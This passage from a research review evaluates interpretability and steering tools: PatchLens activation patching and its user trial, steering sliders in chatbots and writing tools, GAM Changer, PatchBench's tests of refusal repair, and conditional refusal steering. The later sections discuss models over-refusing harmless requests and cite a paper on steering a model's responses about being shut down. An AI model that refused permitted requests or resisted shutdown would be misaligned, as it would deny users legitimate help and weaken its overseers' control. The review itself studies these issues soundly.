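2. The learner clicks the cell for "Tower" at layer 20. The lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.
3. The learner drags that cell onto "um", the last token of "Colosseum", at layer 20.
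4. PatchLens reruns the Colosseum prompt with that one activation replaced and displays the result in a third grid. The model now predicts "Paris".

The patch works because later tokens, such as "city" and "of", take in information from earlier ones through attention. After layer 20, that information comes from the Eiffel Tower's activation instead of the Colosseum's. This shows that the activation was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts, but not that the model keeps the information only there or that layer 20 matters for other landmarks.

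Lincroft and colleagues overstate when they describe the learner as manipulating the words in a cell. The drag copies all 8,192 numbers in the activation, and the words reflect only some of them. The answer would change to "Paris" even if the activation mainly identified the Eiffel Tower and later layers worked out the city. The learner could test this by patching "The Colosseum is made of" in the same way. If the answer changed from stone to iron, the cell must have carried more than a location.

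### When a failed patch looks like a broken tool

From the workshop and earlier research, the team identified five challenges and set a design goal for each:

| Challenge | Design goal | What PatchLens does |
|---|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and the usual charts assume training | Show them as words, in the place where the learner can change them | Combines the lens and the patching controls in one grid |
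| An intervention is only one part of an experiment | Guide learners before they work alone | Supplies worked activities, with hints on request |
| An informative result can look like a malfunction | Make sure that early results can be interpreted | Uses guided prompts that the team has already tested, but also accepts the learner's own |
| A result doesn't show how far it applies | Explain its meaning and limits together | Puts explanations beside each view |
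| The model doesn't behave like a familiar chatbot | Use large models and set expectations | Offers models of up to 405 billion parameters and explains the difference at the start |

The third challenge, perhaps the hardest to remove, is that a beginner can't tell why an experiment failed. Suppose the learner drags the "Tower" cell at layer 70 instead of layer 20, and the answer stays "Rome". The information from "Colosseum" may already have moved to the last token, so the patch came too late. A researcher would try earlier layers and might learn where the information moves, but a beginner can't tell this apart from a bad prompt or a software fault. Problems with prompts can also be hard to spot. A stray space at the end changes which token comes next, and an answer several tokens long appears as a fragment.

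Specialists get puzzling results too. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of a well-known study of how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The original study had identified three attention heads (units within the model's attention steps) that copy the name "Mary" into the answer. Replacing their outputs with averages barely changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", which went from 3.48 to 3.52. A beginner who didn't know, as specialists do, that other heads may take over the copying would have good reason to suspect a fault in the software.

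By starting with tested prompts, PatchLens spares learners this confusion, but it also gives them less practice in interpreting experiments that don't work.

Written explanations have limits as well. The tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* uses a second AI model to describe charts of a model's internals in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered questions about the charts, and even the novices got 95% right. But nobody used the tool without the explanations, so the study can't show how much they helped. The questions also tested whether students understood a finished analysis, which is easier than planning one. The explanations weren't always accurate either, and an automatic check confirmed only 59 of 68 statements about one type of chart.

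### A pilot and a trial with 61 people

Ten philosophy graduate students from a later year of the summer school tried the first complete version of PatchLens for two hours. Nine filled in a standard usability questionnaire, giving the tool an average score of 51.9 out of 100, well below the 68 that counts as acceptable. The students couldn't find their way around the tool without outside guidance, so the team built a walkthrough into it. Two students lost confidence after a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. This was a fault in the tool, which the team fixed.

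For the main trial, Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, which runs GPT-2 in the browser and animates how it gets from text to a prediction. Users of Transformer Explainer can change the text and the randomness of the output, but not the activations. It was a strong competitor, since Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Explainer* that its users answered 73.3% of quiz questions correctly, significantly more than people who studied a blog post or a video.

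| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Had trouble finding or using controls | 11 of 32 | 3 of 29 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 3 of 32 | 13 of 29 |

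The knowledge result is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 2.78 points lower for PatchLens users to 0.34 points higher, so Transformer Explainer may have a real advantage, but the interval rules out a large one for PatchLens. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 points.

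The quiz covered only what both tools could teach, such as how a chatbot's memory feature works and why models state falsehoods. No question involved planning or interpreting a patch, so even clearly higher scores with one tool would have revealed little about people's ability to experiment.

The difference in prompt writing is far too large to be chance, but differences between the tools explain some of it. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its activities encourage users to try their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. Many people also based their prompts on the tutorial's. One tutorial prompt began "Earlier I told you my favorite color", to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, and a participant rewrote it to ask about a favorite pet. Copying a question and changing one part is a sensible way to start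 experimenting, and it's the step the philosophers had found difficult.

However, the team counted prompts, not patches, so the trial doesn't show how many people patched a pair of their own or drew the right conclusion from the result. One participant spent a long time on the drag-and-drop control and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work." The drag may have failed, or the patch may have worked and left the answer unchanged.

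The tools clearly differed on only one of four measures of the participants' experience, mental demand, which was high for both. PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability, and both tools scored below 68. Lincroft and colleagues infer from the written comments that PatchLens users struggled more with the interface than with the subject. The comments only partly support this. The most common complaint about PatchLens, from 12 of its 32 users, was difficulty understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values meant, which is at least partly a difficulty with the subject. The two people who sorted the comments also often disagreed before settling on a final version.

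PatchLens users scored lower on the quiz than the other group but rated their understanding slightly higher. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, hands-on experiments may produce some of the same overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues saw in data scientists reading attribution charts.

An earlier study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), tested 605 people on four AI topics. Interactive lessons raised scores on three, but scores on the fourth, language models, fell. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the way the lesson represented the model may have caused the drop, but scores also fell among people who had no lesson. The simplest explanation is therefore that the second set of questions was harder, not that language models are unusually hard to teach through interaction.

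### From a single patch to a study

The trial tested people's knowledge only once, at the end of a paid session of about an hour, so it can't show how much they learned. It also isn't evidence that historians or economists would adopt PatchLens. The participants were members of the public, not scholars with a research question, and nobody checked whether they used the tool again. The team had already shifted the tool's focus to education after the workshop.

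A scholar who tried to run an experiment in PatchLens would first have a problem with scale. The tool is better suited to finding a hypothesis than to testing one, because it patches only one activation at a time. The team declined a request to allow several at once, to keep the concept simple. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so patching one token at every layer for 50 pairs of prompts takes 4,000 patches, or about 17 hours of dragging at 15 seconds each. A script could do this unattended.

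Researchers who use interventions to study questions from other fields need to vary them systematically. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) takes up a question from linguistics. People who hear "some" often understand "not all", but they make this kind of inference more readily for some words than for others. The study raises the steering strength gradually and traces how a model's interpretation of different words changes, which a single before-and-after comparison couldn't show.

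*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses models as stand-ins for people in four games. Steering with SAEs and probes worked better than basic prompts, but the advantage was smaller over prompts that included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. A social scientist who only needs simulated people to take more risks can probably write a better prompt, but finding out what inside the model produces the risk-taking still requires access to its internals.

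Tools for scholars outside machine learning are appearing, but there is no good evidence that people use them. Murano, a toolkit that Bayat Makou and colleagues built for researchers across disciplines, turns an experiment into a list of ready-made steps. In one example it needed 10 Python statements where NNsight needed 14. That difference helps little if someone can't program, and the developers didn't measure whether people finish faster or make fewer mistakes. A year before PatchLens appeared, NDIF (2025) opened a public test version of Workbench, which lets people explore a 405-billion-parameter model without code.

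Philosophers may also be unrepresentative, because most have never had to design an experiment. *NDIF*, an abstract that presents the project's tools to neuroscientists, compares interventions on a model to lesion studies, in which researchers examine what changes when part of a brain is damaged. People trained in such studies already know about controls and repeated trials, so writing code may be a bigger obstacle for them than designing experiments.

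Philosophers can contribute without running experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that they can clarify concepts, question assumptions, propose research questions and help interpret results. The student who asked about pilots and stewards had a good question and could have given the 50 prompt pairs to a colleague who writes code.

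## Do sliders that steer internals serve users better than prompts?

A product can offer activation steering through a simple control, such as a slider from "budget" to "luxury", and convert the slider's position into a steering strength. In small studies, people found such sliders easier than typing instructions and were about as satisfied with the results. But none of the studies tested a slider that rewrites the prompt, so they don't show that steering was the reason for these results.

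### Three ways to set a steering strength

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built three chatbots for everyday planning, such as choosing a gift or a restaurant. Each steers the model along one preference, and they differ in how they set the strength:

- **SELECT** has a slider from −100 to 100 below the chat, which the user can move at any time.
- **CALIBRATE** sets the strength before the chat begins. It generates two answers at different strengths, asks which the user prefers, and moves the strengths towards the preferred one. If the answers used −60 and 40 and the user slightly prefers the second, the −60 becomes −10, the average of the two. After two or three rounds, the chatbot settles on the midpoint.
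- **LEARN** works in the background. It estimates from each message how dissatisfied the user is and in which direction the answers should move, so a complaint about high prices shifts the strength towards "budget". The chat displays the current setting.

To make the steering vectors, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 sample answers for each side of a preference. They trained a probe to tell the two sides apart and used its coefficients as the vector.

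They first tested the vectors without users, on five open-weight models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. They had the models answer 30 real planning questions and measured whether each answer was more similar to Yelp reviews of, for example, cheap places or expensive ones. Greater strength moved the answers in the intended direction on all five models, but quality suffered outside a range of about −30 to 30 for three of the models and −10 to 10 for the other two.

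The researchers also added typed preferences to the questions. Typed preferences about cost made a significant difference only on Gemma-2-9B, so they chose that model for the user study. On the other four models, a user might have had trouble overruling a badly set slider by typing.

### Fourteen people choosing gifts and restaurants

Each of the 14 participants used the three steered chatbots and an unsteered one that they could control only by typing, with a different planning task for each. Beforehand, they rated their own preferences from 1 to 10. Bo and colleagues then calculated two correlations for each chatbot:

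| Chatbot | Steering strength and answers | User's stated preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| CALIBRATE | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| LEARN | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Typing only | not applicable | 0.11 |

The steered chatbots matched people's preferences better, but CALIBRATE's results make it hard to attribute this to the steering. Its answers matched best, yet they had almost no relation to the steering strength it had chosen. Participants' typed requests probably explain part of this. One participant's calibration ended at −75, strongly towards "budget", but they then repeatedly asked for more luxurious gifts, such as "reputable or designer options". Participants could also type corrections to the unsteered chatbot.

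The correlations are also less certain than their reported significance suggests. With one data point per person, a correlation of 0.46 among 14 people would have a p-value of about 0.1, but the paper reports less than 0.001. The analysis evidently counts each reply separately, although replies to the same person are not independent. A slider marked "budget" and "luxury" also reminds the user to think about price, which is what the score measures in that task, and it would do so whatever mechanism was behind it.

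Ratings of satisfaction, sense of control and likelihood of using the chatbot again did not differ significantly between typing and any steered chatbot. Participants did expect all three steered chatbots to remember their preferences better. Nobody tested this, and a chatbot can also remember a preference without steering, by saving a sentence and adding it to every prompt.

In the result most favourable to steering, every participant gave a steered chatbot their highest rating for likelihood of use. Six favoured SELECT, five LEARN and three CALIBRATE. If the three steered chatbots and the typing version had been equally appealing, there would have been about a 2% chance that nobody favoured typing, although tied ratings could change that figure. The novelty of the steered versions may also have raised their ratings.

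In interviews, participants differed in how much control they wanted. Some liked SELECT because they could set one preference with the slider and type everything else. Others preferred to talk and let LEARN infer the rest, but several participants wanted to see and correct what it had inferred. One participant said the percentage LEARN displayed "felt judgy", and another ignored it. One wanted personalisation only for some purposes, and another wasn't sure a chatbot should remember preferences at all. A participant who found the slider's numbers hard to interpret preferred CALIBRATE's questions, because a model's definition of a word may differ from a person's.

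Bo and colleagues describe their typing-only chatbot as a relatively weak baseline because it gave users no help stating their preferences. A form with a question about budget might have closed much of the gap.

### Turning thirty drafts into sliders

The preferences in Steerable Chatbots were easy to name. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, tried to help with a harder case, in which a writer senses that a draft is wrong but can't say what to change. Their software looks for ways in which the model's own drafts vary and turns these into sliders:

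1. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts in response to the same request.
2. For each draft, the software averages the activations at layer 21 over all the generated tokens, which gives one vector per draft.
3. It applies principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most, and keeps the top three directions.
4. A second model reads drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the difference, for example "Formality".
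5. The software removes sliders with nearly identical names and shows the rest beside the draft, with sample text for each end.

A toy example of the third step uses four drafts and two numbers per activation. Suppose the drafts' average activations are (8, 9), (2, 1), (3, 6.5) and (7, 3.5). Their mean is (5, 5). The first two drafts lie 5 units from it in opposite directions, and the other two lie 2.5 units from it along a line at right angles. The squared distances add up to 62.5, of which the first two drafts contribute 50, so the line through them accounts for 80% of the variance. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). If the draft at (8, 9) is stiff and the one at (2, 1) is chatty, the second model might label this direction "Formality".

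When the user moves the sliders, the software changes the activation h at layer 21 for each new token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the directions, each of length 1, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the slider positions, from −1.5 to 1.5. ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so each slider sets the size of the vector it adds as a proportion of that length. In the toy version, an activation of (4, 3) has length 5. Setting "Formality" to 0.5 adds 5 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2), which gives (5.5, 5). At either end of its range, a slider makes a large change, adding a vector one and a half times as long as the activation itself.

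If none of the sliders fits, the writer can type a name for a new one, and the software builds an ordinary contrast vector for it.

### Less effort and a split vote

Sixteen people revised texts with DimSteer's sliders and with a chat interface that used the same model. They worked on five requests in each interface, including a description of a night market and an urgent message about a software crash, and stopped when they were satisfied. With DimSteer, they were told to rely on the sliders, though they could add sliders of their own.

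| Measure | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand, out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Median effort, out of 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Median frustration, out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Median perceived success, out of 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Preferred overall | 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Felt more in control | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Would rather use for their own writing | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

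The reduction in mental demand is convincing, since all 16 participants reported it. The overall preference for sliders is not statistically reliable, because a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The last row comes closest to measuring adoption, and it shows a tie. People who favoured prompts liked being free to say exactly what they wanted, and several participants asked for both methods together. DimSteer supports both, but the study tested them separately to isolate the effect of the sliders.

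Perceived success is weak evidence that the texts were equally good, because no independent reader compared them. Sliders may save time partly because they offer fewer choices, so writers run out of things to try sooner. The recorded times also vary surprisingly little for people who could revise as long as they liked, from 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders and from 5.3 to 6.2 with prompts.

Participants mostly thought the labels described what the sliders did. They were less sure that a slider changed only what its label said. Their median rating for that statement was 4.5 out of 7, which is not reliably above the neutral midpoint. Thirteen of the 16 participants checked the changes in a view that highlighted differences from the original draft. These users seem to have been suitably cautious, but the check works only for changes they could see and judge in a short text.

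Mallavarapu and Gu emphasize most that sliders can offer changes people had not thought to ask for. All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt. One participant who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable found a slider called "Dissonance" and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

Some of the paper's other examples are less impressive, because the participants had already described the change they wanted well enough to type it into a prompt. One who had asked for "more seriousness" recognised this as "Formality", and another who wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" chose "Directness". Participants wrote down their intentions before seeing the sliders, so the researchers could have counted how often a slider offered something new, but they report only examples and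 the later ratings.

Each slider change took an average of 14.9 seconds, though returning to an earlier setting was faster. At the median of 4.5 changes, the waiting came to about 67 seconds, or a third of the time spent on a task. The delay doesn't explain the results, because both interfaces ran on the same slow server. But people usually move a slider back and forth while watching the effect, and they can't do that if each new setting takes about 15 seconds. A better serving engine would shorten the wait for both prompts and sliders.

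### What readers notice in steered text

A slider is useful only if people can notice the change it makes. For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated texts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model steered towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each person read the responses to one of 19 prompts and scored every emotion from 0 to 7.

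| Target emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed five of the six emotions, but the texts became harder to understand above a strength of about 0.15, especially for disgust and surprise. The large effects in the last column therefore come from settings that a product should probably avoid. The rating for joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell. The exact threshold applies to this setup, which steered every layer, and would be different for DimSteer.

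Readers also noticed side effects that an automatic classifier mostly missed. Texts steered towards fear also seemed sadder to them, and texts steered towards disgust also seemed angrier, but the classifier detected little change beyond the target emotion. A developer who tests a "fear" slider only with a classifier could therefore overestimate how precise it will seem to users. The classifier did detect a side effect in texts steered towards anger, where its score for disgust rose more than its score for anger. Readers found those texts more disgusted and sadder as well as angrier.

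Individual readers often disagreed, although averages over ten readers were fairly consistent for every emotion except surprise. A writer moving a slider has only their own impression to go on and may miss a small step that shows up clearly in the averages. The participants had also passed a test of recognising emotions in text, so they may have been more perceptive than typical users.

Diallo and colleagues did not compare steering with prompting, but *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) did. The researchers read pairs of emotional texts produced by different methods and judged which text expressed the emotion more strongly and which was more fluent. The differences between methods were smaller in their ratings than in GPT-4o's. A small benchmark lead for steering or prompting may therefore make little difference to readers, although these raters were not independent.

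### Sliders that only rewrite the prompt

Unlike a chat window, DimSteer suggests things to change, replaces typing with sliders, and steers the model's activations. Only the last of these acts on the model's internals. Software can do the other two by asking a language model for suggestions and turning each slider position into an instruction, such as "formality: 2 out of 7".

Interfaces without steering have produced similar benefits. *PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) lets writers arrange adjustable controls for attributes such as tone or a character's traits, and sends the chosen values to GPT-4o as text. In a laboratory study with 18 people, the controls reduced mental demand and frustration compared with a chat interface, as DimSteer's sliders did. *Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024) is a text editor modelled on drawing software, with sliders from 0 to 10 for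 formality, sentiment and complexity. In a study, 12 participants edited text more successfully with it than with existing tools, and preferred it.

These studies show that people can find an interface less demanding than chat even when it doesn't change the model's internals. They used different tasks and models, so they can't show that steering adds nothing.

| System | What the controls change | Participants | Compared with |
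|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable Chatbots | Activations | 14 | Chat |
| DimSteer | Activations | 16 | Chat |
| Malleable Prompting | Token probabilities | 12 | Chat |
| PromptCanvas | The prompt | 18 | Chat |
| Textoshop | The prompt | 12 | Existing tools |

The developers of Malleable Prompting came closest to the missing comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, turn a phrase in the user's prompt, such as "enthusiastic", into a slider. The software runs the model with and without the phrase and exaggerates the difference:

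new probability ∝ p₀ × (p₁ / p₀)^λ

Here p₀ is a token's probability without the phrase, p₁ is its probability with it, and λ is the slider setting. Suppose the phrase raises the chance of "thrilled" from 2% to 6%. The chance is then 2% at λ = 0 and 6% at λ = 1. At λ = 2 the formula gives 18%, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. This method changes the model's output probabilities, not its activations, but it still requires more access than most companies give to their closed models.

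In a test without users, the researchers compared Malleable Prompting with writing the slider's value into the prompt. They used Qwen3-8B, and a language model judged how strongly each text showed the attribute, on a scale from 1 to 7. A perfectly calibrated slider would raise the judged intensity by 1 point per step. The average increase was 0.61 points with Malleable Prompting and 0.32 with numbers in the prompt.

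This suggests that a number in a prompt is a poor control, at least for a small model. But the test covered values of λ from −10 to 10, while the finished product allows only 0 to 3, so users may get less of the advantage. Malleable Prompting was no better than prompting for five of the 35 attributes, including "friendly" and "warmth", which are common requests in everyday writing. Some of its largest gains were for "tense", "unstable" and "anger". The researchers also did not test giving each slider position its own carefully worded instruction, which a developer could do.

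In the user study of Malleable Prompting, 12 participants tried to reproduce target texts. They met an average of 3.61 of four requirements with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat. The study didn't include sliders that write numbers into the prompt, so it doesn't show whether those would have done as well.

Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge the same gap in their own study. They did ask eight other people to compare DimSteer's slider names with names suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot, but nobody moved a slider, so the comparison tests only the suggestions. The eight people chose DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 cases. Five chose it more often, one chose Luna's more often, and two were evenly split, which could easily be chance. They judged individual suggestions useful at about the same rate, 81% for DimSteer and 84% for Luna. They judged 29% of DimSteer's suggestions both useful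 and unexpected, compared with 17% of Luna's.

A product might benefit from reading activations even if it doesn't steer them. In earlier work by Mallavarapu and Gu, 73% of the leading directions found in activations matched a style change that people had asked for, compared with 38% of those found by applying the same analysis to the text alone. A developer could use activations to find sliders and then use prompts to apply the changes. No study has tested this combination with users.

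To find out what steering adds, researchers would need to give people identical sliders on the same model and vary only whether a slider changes the prompt or the activations. Independent readers would then judge the texts without knowing which method produced them. For a company choosing what to build, it is more relevant to compare a steered open-weight model with a prompted current frontier model. The steered models in these user studies had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger models probably follow instructions about degree more accurately.

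The answer matters for adoption because a company can add a slider that rewrites prompts to almost any model it rents, but usually has to host an open-weight model to add one that steers activations. If the two feel the same to users, DimSteer's lower mental demand is a reason to build better interfaces, but not to steer activations. PromptCanvas, whose controls change only the prompt, has the best evidence so far of use outside a laboratory, from ten people who used it for two weeks.

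## What changes to tools and research practice are proposed, and do they work?

A slider gives people an easy way to steer a model, but they still have to work out what else the change did, which requests it should apply to and how strong it should be. Developers have proposed tools that would do more of this work, in addition to explanations, previews, reset buttons and faster serving software. The evidence for the proposals is uneven:

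| Barrier | Proposed change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't see side effects | Show the effect on a whole test set beside the local fix | Tested with users, but on simple transparent models |
| A steering vector affects every request | Steer only when a condition is met | Tested only on models |
| Layers, components and strengths take time to choose | Let software choose them | Tested only on models |
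| Interventions need special serving software | Ship the change as an ordinary adapter file | Apparently untested as a way to win users |
| Experiments take programming and many runs | Let AI agents run them | Some use by researchers, apparently untested with practitioners |

### Seeing the effect on other cases

In the SemanticLens study by Labarta and colleagues, one participant wanted a global score next to each local fix, and another wanted results for a full test set. Two participants worried that changes would accumulate until nobody could tell which one had caused a result.

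A tool from 2022 already had most of what these people wanted, though it worked on a much simpler kind of model. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, presented GAM Changer, an editor for generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a fixed starting value, and f₁(x₁) might be the contribution of a patient's age. A doctor who finds a mistake in the age curve can drag that part of it up or down without changing the other curves.

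During editing, one panel recalculates the model's accuracy in real time on up to 5,000 stored cases. It can cover all the cases, only those the edit affects, or a chosen group such as women. A second panel shows what else the affected cases have in common, and a third keeps a history of the edits, with notes on the reasons for them and a way to undo them.

Wang's team used the tool on a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. The predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about that of someone 30 years younger. A physician on the team feared that very old patients would miss out on care, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, or two people in a sample of 5,000. But the edit affected only 28 patients, so the two new false alarms were 7% of that group. The second panel also showed that the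 group was disproportionately female, because women live longer.

Such a readout can mislead if the test data contain the same flaw as the model. The pneumonia model also rated people with asthma as less likely to die, perhaps because hospitals had treated them sooner and more intensively. The team removed the effect of asthma so that these patients would not miss care they needed. That repair would tend to lower the model's measured accuracy on data from the same source.

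Seven data scientists who already used additive models then tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment, for about an hour each. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its ease of use 6.14 on average, and all seven gave it the top mark for enjoyment. The ratings don't measure whether their edits improved the model, and participants often disagreed about what would improve it. Five thought that one odd-looking stretch of a curve made sense, but two of those five would still have changed it. Another concern was abuse, since "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

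The tool probably appealed to them partly because they already edited models in slower ways. Some dropped an input whose curve looked wrong, and one trained many versions and picked one with sensible curves. In finance, they also had a legal reason to do this, because lenders have to explain their decisions to applicants. Few engineers who work with language models already edit activations in a way that a better tool could speed up.

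Building the same display for a language model is also harder. An edit to the age curve above 100 affects only people over 100, but a steering vector can affect any request, so the developer has to decide which requests to check. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, propose checking the close neighbours of the case that the developer wanted to fix. They collected 400 harmful requests that open-weight models had actually answered, 50 for each of eight models. The goal of a repair is to make the model refuse. For each request, another language model writes 29 related prompts:

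- 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse the dangerous words

One score is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts, including the original, that the model refuses. The other is the percentage of the 10 harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. If a repaired model refuses all 20 harmful prompts and 6 of the harmless ones, it scores 100% and 40%. MMLU might not reveal that the model refuses harmless prompts, because few of its questions resemble a request about weapons.

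Canesse and colleagues tested plain refusal steering and three methods designed to be more selective. They found that steering could block the harmful variants and barely change the MMLU score, while making the model refuse far too many of the harmless neighbours. The score for the neighbours could understate the damage, because it counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the reply is wrong or garbled. A useful display would therefore need an overall score, a score for the neighbours and some sample replies. Nobody appears to have tested such a display with people who steer neural networks.

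### Steering only some requests

Over-refusal is the problem that conditional activation steering was meant to solve. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch g to the usual formula:

h′ = h + g · αv

g = 1 if sim(h, c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The condition vector c comes from contrasting examples, as a steering vector does, but these examples differ in the kind of request and not in the kind of reply. The function sim measures how closely the activation h lines up with c, and θ is the threshold. More exactly, sim is the cosine of the angle between h and its projection onto c, which works out as

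sim(h, c) = |h·c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

In a toy version, c = (0, 3, 4), the threshold is 0.5, and the vector that produces refusals, already scaled, is (2, 0, 0):

| Request | Activation h | sim(h, c) | Switch | Activation h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (0, 4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 1 | (2, 4, 3) |
| Harmless | (4, 3, 0) | 9/25 = 0.36 | 0 | (4, 3, 0) |

(In practice, Lee and colleagues add a nonlinear step, and at some layers a low similarity turns steering on instead of a high one.) Once steering starts, it continues for the rest of the reply. A developer can combine conditions, for example to refuse hate speech and adult content, or reverse one, to refuse everything except legal questions.

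In one example, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters was asked to name two countries that use the euro. It refused under plain refusal steering but answered under conditional steering, although the first item it named was the European Union, which is not a country.

This approach relies on detecting concepts, which steering vectors did much better in AxBench than controlling text. But if the target is rare, even a good detector can trigger steering on many of the wrong requests. If 1% of a million requests are harmful, and the switch catches 95% of those but also reacts to 2% of the harmless ones, it will steer 9,500 harmful requests and 19,800 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the steered requests are mistakes. That is still far fewer mistakes than steering every request, which would affect all 990,000 harmless ones.

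For refusals, though, a developer who can detect the harmful request hardly needs to steer, because the software can send a fixed refusal without running the model any further. If the detector is a separate classifier that reads the text, this also works with a rented closed model. Conditional steering makes more sense when the model has to write a new reply, such as a gentler answer to a customer in distress. Even then, the software could instead add an instruction to the prompt whenever the detector flags a request. Practitioners would benefit most from a study that compares conditional steering with this use of prompting.

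The same difficulty arises in an application to logical reasoning. Models, like people, tend to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds plausible. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) describes a method that uses a condition vector to detect from the activations whether an argument is valid, then steers the model in one direction or the other accordingly. This raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But if the task is only to judge whether the argument is valid, the detector's output already gives the answer.

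Newer methods also select which parts of an activation to change. *GAPS* (Haider, 2026) first excludes every neuron whose values don't reliably separate examples with the unwanted concept from examples without it. At each token, it then compares each remaining neuron's value with two bell curves, one for each kind of example. If a neuron is usually around 3 in rude text and around 1 in polite text, with the same spread, a value of 2.6 would trigger steering and a value of 1.2 would not. This comparison takes about as much computation as adding the steering vector, but it too has to run inside the serving engine.

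### Letting software choose the settings

Lee and colleagues automated part of the setup by searching over combinations of the condition's layer, its threshold, and whether high or low similarity should trigger it. They still chose the refusal vector's strength and layers by hand. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat, and the search takes up most of that time. That is acceptable for research but slow for an engineer who could rewrite a prompt instead.

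*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) goes further with a system, tested on a small Qwen model, that sets the steering strength automatically. A classifier first checks whether the user's message is about shutting the model down. If steering is needed, the system tries up to five strengths and keeps the smallest that meets two conditions, one on the change in the response and one on the output probabilities. Preferring the smallest is sensible because side effects usually grow with strength, but trying several strengths takes more computation than trying one.

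How well automatic settings work depends on the goal the software optimises. Goodfire's Auto Steer also chose its own components and strengths, and it made models much less accurate. A search that scores settings only on the intended behaviour will tend to pick ones that are too strong. The chosen setting also needs testing on fresh examples, because the best of many settings will look better on the examples used to choose it than it really is. Nobody appears to have tried any of this automation with practitioners, so how much time it would save them is unknown.

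### Adapter files and AI agents

Another way to make interventions easier to use is to package them in a form that serving engines already accept. LoRA adapters are one such form. In the smallest version, each of the adapter's two thin matrices is a single vector, and together they change a weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + vaᵀ

W′x = Wx + (a·x)v

For an input x, the adapter adds the vector v with strength a·x. This is activation steering with a strength that depends on the input, much like the token-by-token method of Heyman and Vandeputte. A steering vector with the same strength for every input doesn't fit this format, because it is equivalent to a bias.

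A developer could therefore ship some interventions as ordinary adapters, which a customer could load, switch and remove with existing software. This would remove an engineering obstacle, but the customer would still need an open-weight model or a provider that accepts adapters. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to establish whether steering improves on a small adapter trained in the usual way, and shipping steering as an adapter would invite that comparison. Steering-based adapters might appeal most to teams with little data, because the best steering methods beat LoRA on AxBench when data was scarce.

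AI agents could remove another obstacle, the need to program. An agent could write a script for repeated patching that would take a PatchLens user hours of dragging. Nanda, Smith and colleagues consider it one of interpretability's successes that some investigations are now systematic enough for agents to run.

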